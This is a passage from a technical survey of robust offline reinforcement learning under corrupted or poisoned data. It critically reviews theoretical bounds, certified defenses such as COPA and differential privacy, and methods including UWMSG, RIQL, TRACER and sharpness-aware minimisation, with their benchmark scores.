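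If all the records are correct, with independent noise of standard deviation 1, this protection raises the slope's standard error from 0.71 to 0.91, because the method gives less weight to the most informative record. It does this whether or not the record is wrong, since the weights depend only on states and actions, not on rewards or next states. In the tabular case, all records of the same state-action pair get the same weight, so the pair's average does not change, and the weights affect the result only through the pessimism penalty.

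Combining these weights with pessimistic value iteration gives a loss of order

$$\frac{Hd^{3/2}}{\sqrt n} + \frac{d\,\zeta}{n}$$

in linear models, apart from logarithmic factors. The first term would be there without corruption. By adapting Zhang and colleagues' lower bound to $\zeta$, Ye and colleagues show that no method can improve on the second term except by constants and logarithms.

If each episode has one step, so that each record is an episode, and 1% of 10,000 records are corrupted by 1 each, then $\zeta = 100$. With $d = 10$, the corruption term is $10\times100/10{,}000 = 0.1$, or a tenth of the largest possible return, which Ye and colleagues scale to 1. With 100,000 records and the same 1% rate, $\zeta$ is 1,000 and the corruption term is still 0.1. The extra data lowers the first term from 0.32 to 0.1, but the corruption term falls only if the share of corrupt records falls.

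Ye and colleagues present their bound's linear dependence on $\zeta$ as an advance on the square-root dependence in Zhang and colleagues' bound. This comparison overstates the improvement, because the $d\zeta/n$ term assumes data that cover every direction well, and Zhang and colleagues' bound is also linear in that setting. The more general version of Ye and colleagues' bound requires coverage of only the optimal policy and is also linear in $\zeta$, but it contains a coverage coefficient that depends on the weights.

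The method also requires knowing $\zeta$, because the theorem sets $\alpha$ in proportion to $1/\zeta$. When $\zeta$ is unknown, Ye and colleagues suggest $\alpha$ of order $1/\sqrt n$, which keeps the loss at the order of the clean bound as long as $\zeta$ is at most about $\sqrt n$. The 10,000-record example is at that limit, since $\sqrt{10{,}000} = 100$. Any larger dataset with the same corruption rate exceeds it.

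### UWMSG in experiments

Uncertainty-weighted MSG (UWMSG) is the version for neural networks. It trains ten Q-networks, each with its own target as in MSG, and divides each squared TD error by $\sigma(s,a)^2$, where

$$\sigma(s,a) = \mathrm{clip}\left(\mu\cdot\mathrm{std}_i\left[Q_i(s,a)\right],\,1,\,10\right).$$

A record on which the networks disagree strongly can lose up to 99% of its weight. Ye and colleagues calculate the weights from the current networks without iterating. The networks are trained on the recorded rewards and next states, so UWMSG's weights, unlike the theoretical ones, can respond to a corrupt target. UWMSG penalizes the policy's actions in the same way as MSG.

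They tested it on a medium dataset for HalfCheetah and medium-replay datasets for Walker2d and Hopper, with random or adversarial changes to rewards or next states and ten seeds per setting. These are the average raw returns over the four kinds of corruption:

| Task | UWMSG | MSG | EDAC | SAC-N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 3,471 | 1,177 | 1,841 | 1,747 |
| Walker2d | 1,712 | 943 | 12 | −1 |
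| Hopper | 1,455 | 1,130 | 37 | 75 |
| Average | 2,213 | 1,084 | 630 | 607 |

Ye and colleagues report an average improvement of 104% for UWMSG over MSG. About two-thirds of the gain comes from HalfCheetah, which has much larger raw returns than the other tasks. The improvement on Hopper is 29%. Results also varied widely between seeds. With random changes to HalfCheetah's next states, UWMSG averaged 1,425 with a standard deviation of 1,660.

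The corruption settings differed between tasks, from 10% to 30% of records, and the next-state changes were as small as 0.3 standard deviations on Walker2d. Ye and colleagues also tuned the factor $\mu$ for each setting, choosing from five values, while MSG has no such factor. This tuning used scores from a clean simulator, which someone with only a corrupt log would not have. UWMSG later averaged below behaviour cloning on much smaller datasets, which suggests that the weights help less when data are scarce.

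In some settings, the learning curves for EDAC and SAC-N rose at first and then collapsed. Ye and colleagues suggest that the effect of corruption has to accumulate through TD learning before it ruins the policy. A short training run could therefore make a method look more robust than it is.

These experiments test the idea of weighting more than they test the theorem. Ye and colleagues estimate that $\zeta$ is between 9,000 and six million, far above $\sqrt n$, for datasets of roughly 300,000 to a million transitions. However, the estimates use the tasks' own reward scale, while the theorem assumes that an episode's rewards add up to at most 1.

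### Heavy-tailed rewards

Zhang and colleagues' regression guarantees assume sub-Gaussian noise, whose extreme values are about as rare as those of a normal distribution. Rewards that are usually zero and occasionally very large fit that assumption poorly. Suppose an action earns 100 once in a hundred attempts and nothing otherwise, so its mean reward is 1 and its standard deviation $\sigma$ is about 10. An adversary who can alter 1% of the action's records can erase practically every success. The log then looks exactly like that of an action that never earns anything, so no estimator can distinguish the two.

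The error here is 1, which is about $\sigma\sqrt\epsilon$. If the rewards were normally distributed with the same standard deviation, the adversary could cause an unavoidable error of only about $\sigma\epsilon$, or 0.1. Heavy tails can raise the lasting loss from order $\epsilon$ to order $\sqrt\epsilon$, even when the data cover every action well. This makes tasks that reward the learner only at the goal vulnerable.

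The ordinary average and ordinary least squares do much worse than this limit, because one sufficiently large false reward can shift them by any amount. A standard replacement is the median of means, which splits the records into groups, averages each group, and takes the median of the averages. If 10,000 records of an action are split into 400 groups of 25, 100 corrupt records can affect at most 100 groups. The median therefore stays within the range of the 300 clean averages, which typically miss the true mean by about $\sigma/5$. With fewer corrupt records, larger groups would give a smaller error. The median of means does not help with the action whose successes are rare, since its median would be zero, but it prevents errors much larger than $\sigma\sqrt\epsilon$.

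### More features than records

All the bounds above become useless when the model has more features than the dataset has records. *Sparse Offline Reinforcement Learning with Corruption Robustness* (Tran, Nika and colleagues, 2026) studies this case, assuming that only $s$ of the $d$ features affect rewards and transitions and that the learner does not know which.

Tran and colleagues show that least-squares value iteration with a regression step designed for sparse models can fail even on clean data, if the data cover only one good policy. The failure comes from the penalty on each state and action. A thousand records span at most 1,000 directions, so in a model with 10,000 features almost every action points partly in a direction with no data. Because the $s$ relevant features are unknown, the penalty has to allow for all 10,000, and it becomes too large for the guarantee to hold.

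Tran and colleagues replace value iteration with an actor-critic method. The critic uses sparse robust regression to make a pessimistic estimate of how well the current policy would do, without a separate penalty for every state and action. The actor then improves the policy against that estimate. When the data cover one good policy, the lasting loss is of order $H^3\sqrt{s\kappa\epsilon}$, where $s$ is the number of features that matter and $\kappa$ is a version of the relative condition number for sparse directions. In their comparison, Zhang and colleagues' bound has $d$, the total number of features, in place of $s$. With 10,000 features of which ten matter, the new bound is about 32 times smaller. It does not contradict the lower bound of $dH\epsilon$, because that bound relies on problems in which all $d$ features matter.

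Without corruption, the loss shrinks only as $N^{-1/4}$, so halving it takes 16 times as many trajectories. The regression method behind the $\sqrt\epsilon$ bound also has to search over subsets of features, which is infeasible for large problems. A faster method exists, but its squared prediction error is proportional to $\sqrt\epsilon$ instead of $\epsilon$. At 1% corruption, that is 0.1 instead of 0.01, ignoring constants.

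### Certificates from voting

Bounds with hidden constants are of little use to a developer who wants to know how far to trust a particular policy. *COPA* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022) offers the first certificates that a developer can compute for offline reinforcement learning under general data poisoning. Like the median of means, the method splits the data into groups, so an attacker who alters a few trajectories can spoil only a few groups.

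COPA assigns each trajectory to one of $u$ partitions by hashing that trajectory alone, so altering one trajectory cannot move any other to a different partition. It trains a separate policy on each partition, and in each state the policies vote on the action. Adding or removing one trajectory changes at most one policy. Replacing a trajectory counts as two changes, a removal and an addition.

Suppose 35 of 50 policies vote to brake and ten vote for the runner-up action. If 12 votes change, braking still has at least 23 votes and the runner-up has at most 22, so the chosen action stays the same. In general, the vote is safe against $K$ changes if the margin is more than $2K$. By this rule, even a unanimous vote of 50 policies is safe against only 24 changes. This limit depends on the number of partitions, not the size of the dataset, so the same certificate covers a smaller percentage of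 a larger dataset.

Wu and colleagues also tried adding up the votes from the last few time steps, to protect steps where the vote is close. This works if neighbouring steps call for the same action. It helped in Freeway, an Atari game about crossing a road, but single-step voting was often better in Breakout, an Atari game played with a paddle and ball, and on a simulated highway.

An action certificate covers one state, but a few changed actions can lead an agent to very different states. COPA therefore also certifies a lower bound on the total reward. For a given number of changes to the data, it computes which actions the attacker could force in each state, follows every resulting path through the environment, and uses the lowest total reward on any path as the bound. This requires a deterministic environment and a finite set of actions, and the number of paths grows exponentially with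 the length of the episode.

### Certificates from differential privacy

Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, remove those restrictions with a technique from data privacy. Differential privacy adds calibrated random noise during training so that no few records have much effect on the result. Let $D$ and $\tilde D$ be datasets that differ in at most $r$ records, and let $M$ be the training method. For any set $S$ of possible policies, the method guarantees

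$$\Pr[M(D)\in S] \le e^{\eta}\,\Pr[M(\tilde D)\in S] + \delta.$$

The smaller $\eta$ and $\delta$ are, the less the records matter. More noise lowers $\eta$ for a given $r$, and a larger $r$ raises $\eta$.

Liu and colleagues use this to limit the fall in return. If an episode's total reward always lies between 0 and $b$, the expected return $J$ satisfies

$$J(\tilde\pi) \ge e^{-\eta}\left(J(\pi) - b\delta\right),$$

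where $\pi$ is the policy trained on the clean data and $\tilde\pi$ the policy trained on the poisoned data. With a negligible $\delta$, an $\eta$ of 0.69 guarantees at least half of the clean return, because $e^{-0.69}$ is about 0.5. Another definition of privacy loss, Rényi differential privacy, gave better certificates in all their settings.

Liu and colleagues train 50 policies with different random noise and run each ten times to estimate the expected return $J(\pi)$. They can also use the 50 policies' votes to certify single actions. Unlike in COPA, a poisoned record may affect all 50 policies, but it can shift the probability of each vote only slightly. The certificates for expected return work with continuous actions and random environments.

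Both approaches reduce performance on clean data. The table gives Liu and colleagues' results for deep Q-learning (DQN), a standard value-based method. "Radius" is the average number of altered trajectories that the action certificates tolerate.

| Training | Freeway return | Freeway radius | Breakout return | Breakout radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 20.1 | – | 385.4 | – |
| COPA, 50 partitions | 16.4 | 10.1 | 325.7 | 6.6 |
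| Privacy, least noise | 16.9 | 32.6 | 366.6 | 3.2 |
| Privacy, medium noise | 16.6 | 58.7 | 320.8 | 7.6 |
| Privacy, most noise | 16.0 | 102.4 | 268.4 | 16.9 |

COPA's partitioning, which protects against corruption, lowered the return by 18% on Freeway and 15% on Breakout, probably in part because each policy learns from only a fiftieth of the data. Liu and colleagues' method tolerated a lot of noise on Freeway but not on Breakout, where the most noise lowered DQN's return by 30% and that of another algorithm, C51, by 74%. On HalfCheetah, IQL's score fell from 96.5 to between 90.5 and 83.4, depending on the noise.

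When the two methods earned similar returns, the privacy method's average radius was almost six times COPA's on Freeway but only slightly larger on Breakout. Liu and colleagues claim a fivefold advantage in the largest radius in any state.

Liu and colleagues' most striking result is a guarantee that expected return on Freeway would fall by no more than 50% with 7.17% of the data poisoned, compared with 0.008% for COPA. On Breakout the figures are 2.05% and 0.0075%. The two methods' figures are not directly comparable, because Liu and colleagues certify the expected return over full episodes, while COPA certifies the reward along one deterministic run. The size of COPA's search also limited it to 400 of Freeway's usual 2,000 steps, where the highest reward it could certify was 5.

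COPA's 0.008% also presumably refers to a much larger dataset than Liu and colleagues' 7.17%. Their Freeway dataset has 976 trajectories, so 7.17% is 70 trajectories, but 0.008% would be less than a tenth of one.

The 7% applies when an attacker alters whole trajectories and leaves the other 93% untouched. If the attacker can pick individual transitions, Liu and colleagues' certificates tolerate about ten times as many transitions as trajectories, which would be roughly 700 of the two million transitions, or 0.035%. Standard simulated noise, which alters 30% of transitions throughout the dataset, would affect practically every trajectory and is far outside either certificate. A sensor with a tiny constant bias is also far outside both, because it alters every record and the certificates limit the number of altered records, however small the changes.

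Both reward certificates also require running policies in the environment or a simulator of it, which many users of offline learning cannot do. A user who can do this could measure the return of their existing policy directly. The reward certificates are therefore most useful to someone who has trusted data and wants to know how much the return could fall if someone later tampered with it.

COPA's action certificates depend only on the votes in a given state, and they also apply when the dataset is already corrupt. If an attacker has made up to 12 changes to the dataset, and the vote in some state is certified against 12 changes, then training on the clean data would have led to the same action in that state. That action may still be poor, since the certificate guarantees only that it matches the one from clean data.

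## Robust value and policy learning

A TD method can withstand some corruption if it limits how far a bad target can move a value estimate and how far a bad estimate can move the policy. IQL limits only the effect of bad estimates on the policy. Researchers have tried to limit the effect of bad targets too, by changing IQL's losses, record weights or optimiser. Most of their tests use the MuJoCo medium-replay datasets with the standard corruption rate of 30% and scale of 1.

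### Why weighted copying limits the damage

Suppose two recorded actions are equally common in a state and worth 1.0 and 0.9, and corruption raises the second estimate to 1.1. A policy that maximises the estimate switches entirely from the first action to the second. IQL weights each action by the exponential of its advantage, so with $\beta = 1$ the probability of the first action falls only from 52.5% to 47.5%.

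Yang and colleagues turned this idea into a theorem. With unlimited clean data, IQL's weighted copying would produce the policy

$$\pi_E(a|s) \propto \pi_\mu(a|s)\,\exp\big(\beta\,[\mathcal{T}V^* - V^*](s,a)\big),$$

where $\pi_\mu$ is the behaviour policy, $V^*$ is the optimal value function and $\mathcal{T}V^*$ is the expected TD target computed from it. With corrupted data, the recorded action frequencies replace $\pi_\mu$ and wrong targets replace $\mathcal{T}V^*$, which gives a different policy $\tilde\pi_E$.

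The theorem measures corruption with two numbers per record. The first, $\zeta_i$, is the largest error that wrong rewards and next states could cause in the expected target. The second, $\zeta_i'$, covers wrong states and actions, and is the largest ratio, in either direction, between the recorded and true probabilities of any action in that state. The cumulative corruption level is

$$\zeta = \sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(2\zeta_i + \log\zeta_i'\right).$$

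For $\beta = 1$, the return that IQL loses by training on corrupted data instead of clean data satisfies

$$V^{\pi_{IQL}} - V^{\tilde\pi_{IQL}} \le \frac{\sqrt{2M}\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\left(\sqrt{\epsilon_1}+\sqrt{\epsilon_2}\right) + \frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{M\zeta}{N}}.$$

$R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward, and $\epsilon_1$ and $\epsilon_2$ measure the trained networks' errors in copying $\pi_E$ and $\tilde\pi_E$. These errors usually shrink as the dataset grows. The coverage assumption is that no state-action pair is more than $M$ times as common under $\pi_E$ as in the clean data, or under $\tilde\pi_E$ as in the corrupted data.

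The second term measures the effect of corruption. A target error of $\zeta_i$ multiplies an action's weight by at most $e^{\zeta_i}$. Rescaling the weights to sum to one can contribute the same factor again, so the action's probability changes by a factor of at most $e^{2\zeta_i}$, or $e^{2\zeta_i}\zeta_i'^2$ if states and actions are wrong too. The proof averages the logarithm of this factor over the data, so wrong actions affect the term only logarithmically. It then converts the average into a difference in action probabilities, which introduces the square root, and converts that into a difference in return. One factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ comes from the size of the values and the other from repeating the difference at every step.

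With $\gamma = 0.99$, these two factors multiply to 10,000. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no policy can lose more than 100, but the corruption term is at least $20{,}000\sqrt{\zeta/N}$ because $M \ge 1$. Suppose all states and actions are correct, but 30% of the records have targets that are off by 0.01. Then $\zeta/N = 0.006$, and the bound is about 1,550. If the wrong targets were off by 1 instead, the bound would drop below 100 only if fewer than one record in 80,000 were corrupt.

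Yang and colleagues describe IQL as robust under the "mild assumption" that $\zeta$ grows more slowly than $N$, because the corruption term then vanishes. But their experiments all use a fixed corruption rate, which makes $\zeta$ grow in proportion to $N$, so none of them meets this assumption.

The theorem also assumes that IQL has already found the correct $V^*$, so it covers only the policy step and not how errors spread through bootstrapping. Yang and colleagues defend the assumption with a separate argument that requires unlimited data and target errors that average zero. Taken literally, the definition of $\zeta_i'$ also makes it infinite whenever the log lacks an action that the behaviour policy might have taken in that state, which is always the case with continuous actions.

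The better evidence for weighted copying is the near-zero score that IQL got when its policy maximised $Q$ directly.

### How Robust IQL works

Robust IQL (RIQL) keeps IQL's policy step and makes three changes elsewhere. The simplest is observation normalisation, which subtracts the mean of each state dimension and divides by its standard deviation, both computed over the recorded states and next states together. Earlier work found that this makes little difference on clean data, but Yang and colleagues found that it improved IQL in most corrupted settings. They suggest that it stops dimensions with large values from dominating.

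The mean and standard deviation used for normalisation are not robust themselves. The standard noise raises the standard deviation by only about 5%, which is harmless. But if a sensor with a standard deviation of 1 recorded a value of one million once in 200,000 readings, the standard deviation would rise to about 2,200, and normalisation would reduce all the other readings to nearly the same number.

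The second change is to the loss for the Q-networks. RIQL replaces the squared loss with the Huber loss,

$$l_H^\delta(x) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{x^2}{2\delta} & \text{if } |x|\le\delta,\\[2mm] |x| - \dfrac{\delta}{2} & \text{if } |x|>\delta,\end{cases}$$

where $x$ is the gap between the target and the estimate. Under the squared loss, a target pulls harder the further away it is. Under the Huber loss, all targets more than $\delta$ away pull equally hard.

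In the earlier example of a misread next state, the three targets were 0.9, 0.9 and 9, and the squared loss gave an estimate of 3.6. With $\delta = 1$, the two correct targets each pull the estimate $q$ down with a force of $q - 0.9$, and the wrong one pulls it up with a force of 1, so

$$2(q - 0.9) = 1, \qquad q = 1.4.$$

If the wrong target were 900 instead of 9, the Huber estimate would still be 1.4, while the squared loss would give about 300. A smaller $\delta$ moves the estimate closer to the median (0.95 at $\delta = 0.1$), and a larger one moves it closer to the mean (2.4 at $\delta = 3$).

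The Huber loss treats a rare high reward in the same way as a corrupted record. If an action earns 10 one time in ten and nothing otherwise, its mean reward is 1, but the Huber estimate with $\delta = 1$ is 0.11, however many records there are. Yang and colleagues prove that Huber regression converges to the correct expected targets as the dataset grows, even if the targets are so heavy-tailed that their variance is infinite. But the proof requires errors that average zero and "a proper parameter" $\delta$, which for skewed outcomes like these would have to grow with the dataset, whereas RIQL keeps $\delta$ fixed. The proof also treats each state-action pair separately, as in a table, while RIQL uses neural networks.

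The third change replaces IQL's minimum of two Q-estimates with a quantile of $K$ estimates. The minimum gives less weight to uncertain records, but it can make values fall without limit when next states are wrong. RIQL trains $K$ networks, sorts their estimates for each recorded action in ascending order, and takes the $\alpha$-quantile, which is the value at position $\alpha(K-1)+1$, interpolated if the position is not a whole number. RIQL uses this quantile both to fit $V$ and to weight the recorded actions. With two networks and $\alpha = 0$, the quantile equals IQL's minimum.

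Suppose five networks output estimates of 4, 9, 10, 10 and 11. The minimum is 4, and the quantile is 6 at $\alpha = 0.1$, 9 at $\alpha = 0.25$ and 10 at $\alpha = 0.5$. If the lowest estimate then falls to −1,000, the quantile at $\alpha = 0.1$ falls to about −596, but those at $\alpha = 0.25$ and $\alpha = 0.5$ don't change.

This resistance to one bad network probably matters more than the average size of the penalty. Yang and colleagues' approximation for normally distributed estimates gives five networks a penalty of about 0.50 standard deviations with $\alpha = 0.25$, only slightly less than IQL's 0.56, and about 0.86 with $\alpha = 0.1$. For noisy next states in Hopper, where IQL's values collapsed, they chose $\alpha = 0.5$, the median, which gives no penalty on average.

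These changes are cheap. RIQL took 9.2 seconds per 1,000 training steps, compared with 8.7 for IQL and 28.9 for Decision Transformer.

### What Robust IQL gained

When it appeared in 2023, RIQL had the highest average score of the methods that Yang and colleagues tested, under both random and adversarial corruption. The table averages its scores over HalfCheetah, Walker2d and Hopper:

| Corrupted element | IQL, random | RIQL, random | IQL, adversarial | RIQL, adversarial |
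|---|---|---|---|---|
| State | 33.5 | 39.4 | 34.4 | 52.2 |
| Action | 63.3 | 72.7 | 31.0 | 53.8 |
| Reward | 59.1 | 70.5 | 57.8 | 65.0 |
| Next state | 18.6 | 57.6 | 9.3 | 54.0 |
| Average | 43.6 | 60.0 | 33.1 | 56.2 |

More than half of the improvement under random corruption, and almost half under adversarial corruption, came from the cases where next states were corrupted. The Huber loss and the quantile both target the problems that corrupted next states cause in IQL.

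Doubling the scale of the random noise made little difference to RIQL or IQL. On Walker2d and Hopper, RIQL averaged 70.5 at a scale of 1 and 71.6 at a scale of 2, while IQL went from 47.6 to 46.6. Doubling the adversarial scale did much more harm, lowering RIQL from 66.0 to 46.6 and IQL from 33.5 to 20.8.

The Huber loss can help greatly against adversarial attacks on rewards. At a scale of 2, the attack replaces 30% of the rewards with −2 times their true value, so the average recorded reward is a tenth of the true one. On Walker2d, IQL scored 22.9 and RIQL scored 81.1. Because the Huber loss limits the influence of distant targets, it can fit the 70% of rewards that are correct, while the squared loss fits the average. This protection is not reliable, however, since on Hopper RIQL scored only 35.5 against IQL's 24.7.

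RIQL also did better than IQL on medium-expert data (95.3 versus 81.5) and in the four sparse-reward mazes (34.5 versus 19.4), where behaviour cloning, Decision Transformer and EDAC all scored zero. The state noise in the mazes was milder, at a scale of 0.3 standard deviations.

Noisy states remained RIQL's main weakness under random corruption. On HalfCheetah it scored 27.3, below behaviour cloning's 33.4. Yang and colleagues attribute this to additional distribution shift, since the policy trains on noisy states but runs on clean ones. The Huber loss does little to help, because a wrong state often comes with an ordinary target. Decision Transformer, which can compare a state with the ones before it, averaged 51.1 with noisy states in the same study.

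Yang and colleagues removed the changes one at a time to see what each contributed, using Walker2d and Hopper data with 20% corruption in each of the four elements. Every removal lowered the score, and removing the Huber loss lowered it most. When they corrupted only one element, normalisation helped whichever element it was. The quantile helped more with corrupted states and actions, and the Huber loss helped more with corrupted rewards and next states. A user who knows that only the actions are unreliable may therefore gain little from the Huber loss.

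### TRACER: inferring values from the whole record

RIQL treats extreme targets as suspicious but does not check whether the parts of a record are consistent with each other. TRACER (2024), from a different team whose first author is also named Rui Yang, attempts this check with Bayesian inference. It uses the recorded states, actions and rewards to infer a probability distribution over an action's value.

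TRACER represents each value distribution by 32 samples, which it trains with a Huber-type TD loss. Three small networks each predict the mean and standard deviation of one element of the recorded data: the action from the state, reward, next state and value; the reward from the state, action and value; and the state from the action, reward and value. TRACER then replaces one recorded element at a time with its prediction, and a further loss trains the value distribution to stay close to what it was with the recorded element.

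For example, suppose a cart speeds up from 0.50 to 0.54 m/s in a tenth of a second, but the log records its acceleration as 0.10 m/s² instead of 0.40. The two speeds imply the correct acceleration, so a network trained on enough similar records could reconstruct it. The consistency loss would then credit the outcome to an acceleration of 0.40 as well as to the recorded 0.10. The reconstruction networks also learn from the corrupted data, so this depends on most of the similar records being correct.

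TRACER approximates the Bayesian posterior. The theoretical loss contains the unknown distributions of the corrupted data, so TRACER swaps the two distributions in its divergence term and assumes that the networks' outputs are normally distributed.

TRACER's other component reduces the influence of suspect records. It estimates the entropy $H$ of each record's value distribution, which measures how spread out the distribution is, and multiplies the record's reconstruction and consistency losses by $1/e^{H}$. It does not apply this weight to the TD loss. For a distribution spread evenly over an interval, $e^H$ is the length of the interval, so a record with a range of 8 gets a quarter of the weight of one with a range of 2, before some rescaling within each batch.

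This helps only if corrupted records have higher entropy than clean ones. TRACER tested this on batches of 32 clean and 32 corrupted records, without showing the learner which were which. During training, the corrupted half had the higher average entropy in a growing share of batches, though the share fluctuated a lot. But comparing averages of 32 records is much easier than judging one record. If a corrupted record had higher entropy than a clean one only 60% of the time, and entropies were normally distributed, the corrupted half would still have the higher average in about 92% of batches. Clean records of actions with naturally variable outcomes will also have high entropy.

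These are TRACER's average scores on the same three tasks. The last two rows are for mixed corruption of all four elements, which leaves errors in 76% of the records:

| Corruption | IQL | RIQL | TRACER |
|---|---|---|---|
| One element, random | 43.6 | 60.0 | 61.1 |
| One element, adversarial | 33.1 | 56.2 | 58.1 |
| All four, random | 20.8 | 23.3 | 28.5 |
| All four, adversarial | 15.7 | 17.3 | 20.6 |

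When one element is corrupted, TRACER and RIQL differ by one or two points, which is well within the variation between seeds in many settings. The TRACER paper reports 18 wins in 24 settings, but its table shows 16 wins and two ties. TRACER's clearest gains under random noise came with noisy states, where it averaged 43.2 to RIQL's 39.4.

With all four elements corrupted, TRACER's average score was 21% higher than RIQL's, but that is a gain of only 4.3 points on a scale where behaviour cloning scored 16. The gains were much larger on medium-expert data with random corruption, where TRACER scored 55.5 on Hopper and 47.0 on Walker2d, compared with 3.9 and 23.6 for RIQL. In two mazes, TRACER scored about 7, while IQL and RIQL both scored zero.

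TRACER's performance still falls steeply as corruption increases. On Hopper, it scored 79.6 with 10% of each element corrupted, 64.0 with 20%, 28.8 with 30% and 19.7 with 50%. RIQL scored lower at every rate, but its own score was higher at 20% (55.9) than at 10% (43.9), which suggests that these figures are noisy.

RIQL with a distributional critic but without the reconstruction networks did worse than TRACER on Walker2d data with all four elements corrupted, so TRACER's gain there did not come only from learning distributions. This comparison used only one dataset. TRACER takes 19.4 seconds per 1,000 training steps, about twice as long as RIQL.

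Their theoretical bound is similar to the IQL theorem. It replaces the square root of $M\zeta/N$ with

$$\sqrt{1-e^{-M\zeta/N}},$$

which can never exceed 1, however severe the corruption. But the bound keeps the factor $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, so at $\gamma = 0.99$ it levels off at no less than 200 times the largest possible loss.

### Sharpness-aware minimisation

In *Enhancing Robustness of Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Data Corruption via Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, Xu and Chen (2025) change the optimiser and keep the existing losses. They suggest that corruption leads networks to sharp minima, where a small change in the weights raises the loss a lot, and that such networks generalise poorly.

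Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) looks for flatter minima in two steps. Given the current weights $\theta$ and loss $L$, it first moves a distance $\rho$ in the direction that raises the loss fastest:

$$\hat\epsilon = \rho\,\frac{\nabla L(\theta)}{\|\nabla L(\theta)\|_2}.$$

It then computes the gradient at $\theta + \hat\epsilon$ and uses it to update the original weights. Suppose two minima both have zero loss, but at distance $x$ the loss is $50x^2$ around the sharp one and $0.5x^2$ around the flat one. With $\rho = 0.1$, the first step raises the loss to 0.5 at the sharp minimum and only 0.005 at the flat one, so the optimiser favours the flat one.

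Xu and Chen apply SAM only to IQL's $V$-network. In a trial with RIQL on HalfCheetah data with noisy states, this raised the score from 26.0 to 29.0, averaged over several values of $\rho$. Applying it only to the policy or only to the Q-networks lowered the score. The choice of $V$ is plausible because $V$ supplies the TD targets, and a smoother $V$ should produce fewer extreme targets.

Their main experiments corrupt either the states alone or a mixture of states, actions and rewards. The table averages both kinds over the three MuJoCo tasks:

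| | IQL | IQL + SAM | RIQL | RIQL + SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 34.5 | 44.4 | 34.0 | 39.5 |
| Adversarial | 22.5 | 36.0 | 38.2 | 40.1 |

SAM improved IQL in all 12 settings, though nearly 80% of the gain under adversarial corruption came from Hopper. In one of those Hopper settings, the score rose from 16.3 to 55.3, with a standard deviation of 27.9 over three seeds. SAM lowered RIQL's score in four of its 12 settings, including a drop from 60.4 to 49.8 on Hopper with adversarial mixed corruption, although Xu and Chen write that SAM "consistently" improves both methods.

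This work is preliminary. Xu and Chen published it in March 2026 as a three-page student abstract in the proceedings of AAAI, an artificial intelligence conference. They did not test wrong next states, which harm IQL the most. Their main results also lack a comparison on clean data, so SAM may be a better optimiser for IQL whether or not the data is corrupted. SAM also slows the training of $V$ because each update requires two gradient computations. Still, SAM is easy to add to an existing method, and IQL's results justify a larger test.

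### Robust policy losses and further online training

RIQL and TRACER make value learning more robust, but both train the policy to copy recorded actions with an ordinary weighted loss. In RIQL's main experiments, this loss is the weighted squared distance between the policy's action and the recorded one, so each record's influence on the policy is proportional to its weight times that distance. A poor action with a weight of 0.05 that lies 10 units away therefore has as much influence as a good action with a weight of 1 that lies half a unit away.

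Corruption-averse advantage-weighted regression (CAWR), a method from 2025, uses robust losses in the policy step and samples records with high advantages more often. Despite its name, it was designed for accurate records of poor exploration, not for false records. Good results on such data show that CAWR is less affected by poor behaviour, but not that it can handle wrong actions, rewards or next states.

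A robust policy loss might well help with wrong action labels that are far from the correct ones. It would help less with a wrong reward that makes a bad action look good, because CAWR's sampling relies on estimated advantages, and the wrong reward could lead it to sample the bad action more often.

Robust Policy Expansion (RPEX), also from 2025, starts with a policy trained on corrupted offline data and continues training online, where some of the new data are also corrupted. It builds on policy expansion, which keeps the offline policy unchanged, trains a second policy alongside it, and uses value estimates to choose between their actions.

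According to the RPEX paper, corruption makes the policy's action distribution heavy-tailed, which makes online exploration inefficient. RPEX counteracts this with inverse probability weighting. The method is relevant when a robot can practise after offline training, but its final scores do not measure how well a method copes with a corrupted dataset alone, since each new trajectory provides more evidence about what actions do.

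### How the scores have held up

Later experiments have made RIQL's lead over Decision Transformer look smaller. In their own tests, Yang and colleagues reported average scores of 60.0 for RIQL and 46.0 for Decision Transformer under random corruption. More than 90% of that lead came from noisy actions, where Decision Transformer averaged only 20.7. In Xu and colleagues' later tests on the full datasets, Decision Transformer scored 52.4 with noisy actions, and its overall average was slightly higher than RIQL's.

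Neither comparison is entirely fair. Shorter training and the trajectory format could explain RIQL's lower average in the later tests, but they do not explain why Decision Transformer gained more than 30 points with noisy actions, because action noise is the same in both formats. The original test probably used poor settings for Decision Transformer.

Xu and Chen's reruns are closer to the original because they used RIQL's published code. With random noise in the states, they got average scores of 33.5 for RIQL and 34.7 for IQL, whereas Yang and colleagues had reported 39.4 and 33.5. Most of RIQL's drop came from Hopper, where it scored 44.1 instead of the reported 62.4. RIQL kept a clear lead under adversarial corruption in the reruns, so that advantage appears real, but its small lead with randomly noisy states may not be.

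The baseline scores in the TRACER paper also differ from those reported elsewhere. The paper gives UWMSG an average of 27.5 under random corruption of single elements, while Yang and colleagues report 34.0 in what should be the same test. With noisy actions on Hopper, the TRACER paper gives 53.4 and Yang and colleagues give 82.0. The 6.5-point gap between the two averages is several times larger than TRACER's 1.1-point lead over RIQL, so the single-element scores are not good evidence that TRACER is better.

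### Choosing settings without a clean simulator

The published scores also depend on tuning that many users could not do. For RIQL, Yang and colleagues searched 24 combinations of two ensemble sizes, three quantiles and four values of $\delta$. They list a separate choice for each task and kind of corruption, with nine different combinations across the 12 random-corruption settings. They presumably chose them by the return in a clean simulator, which is also how they measure all their reported results. IQL used the same expectile and $\beta$ throughout.

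Picking the best of 24 combinations raises the reported score even if all are equally good. If the choice used the same runs as the final results, the expected boost would be about two standard errors. RIQL's scores have an average spread of about 4 points. If that is the standard deviation over four seeds, the standard error is about 2 points and the boost would be around 4. That is much less than RIQL's 16-point lead over IQL under random corruption, but more than TRACER's lead over RIQL.

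The right settings can also differ a lot between kinds of corruption. Yang and colleagues recommend $\delta = 0.1$ for wrong states or actions and $\delta = 1$ for wrong next states. They also suggest a higher quantile when only the next states are wrong. To follow this advice, a user has to know which part of the log is unreliable.

Yang and colleagues' formula implies that the loss resembles the absolute loss as $\delta$ approaches zero and the squared loss when $\delta$ is large, but they write the opposite in their discussion of the settings. Anyone reusing their settings should check which version the code implements.

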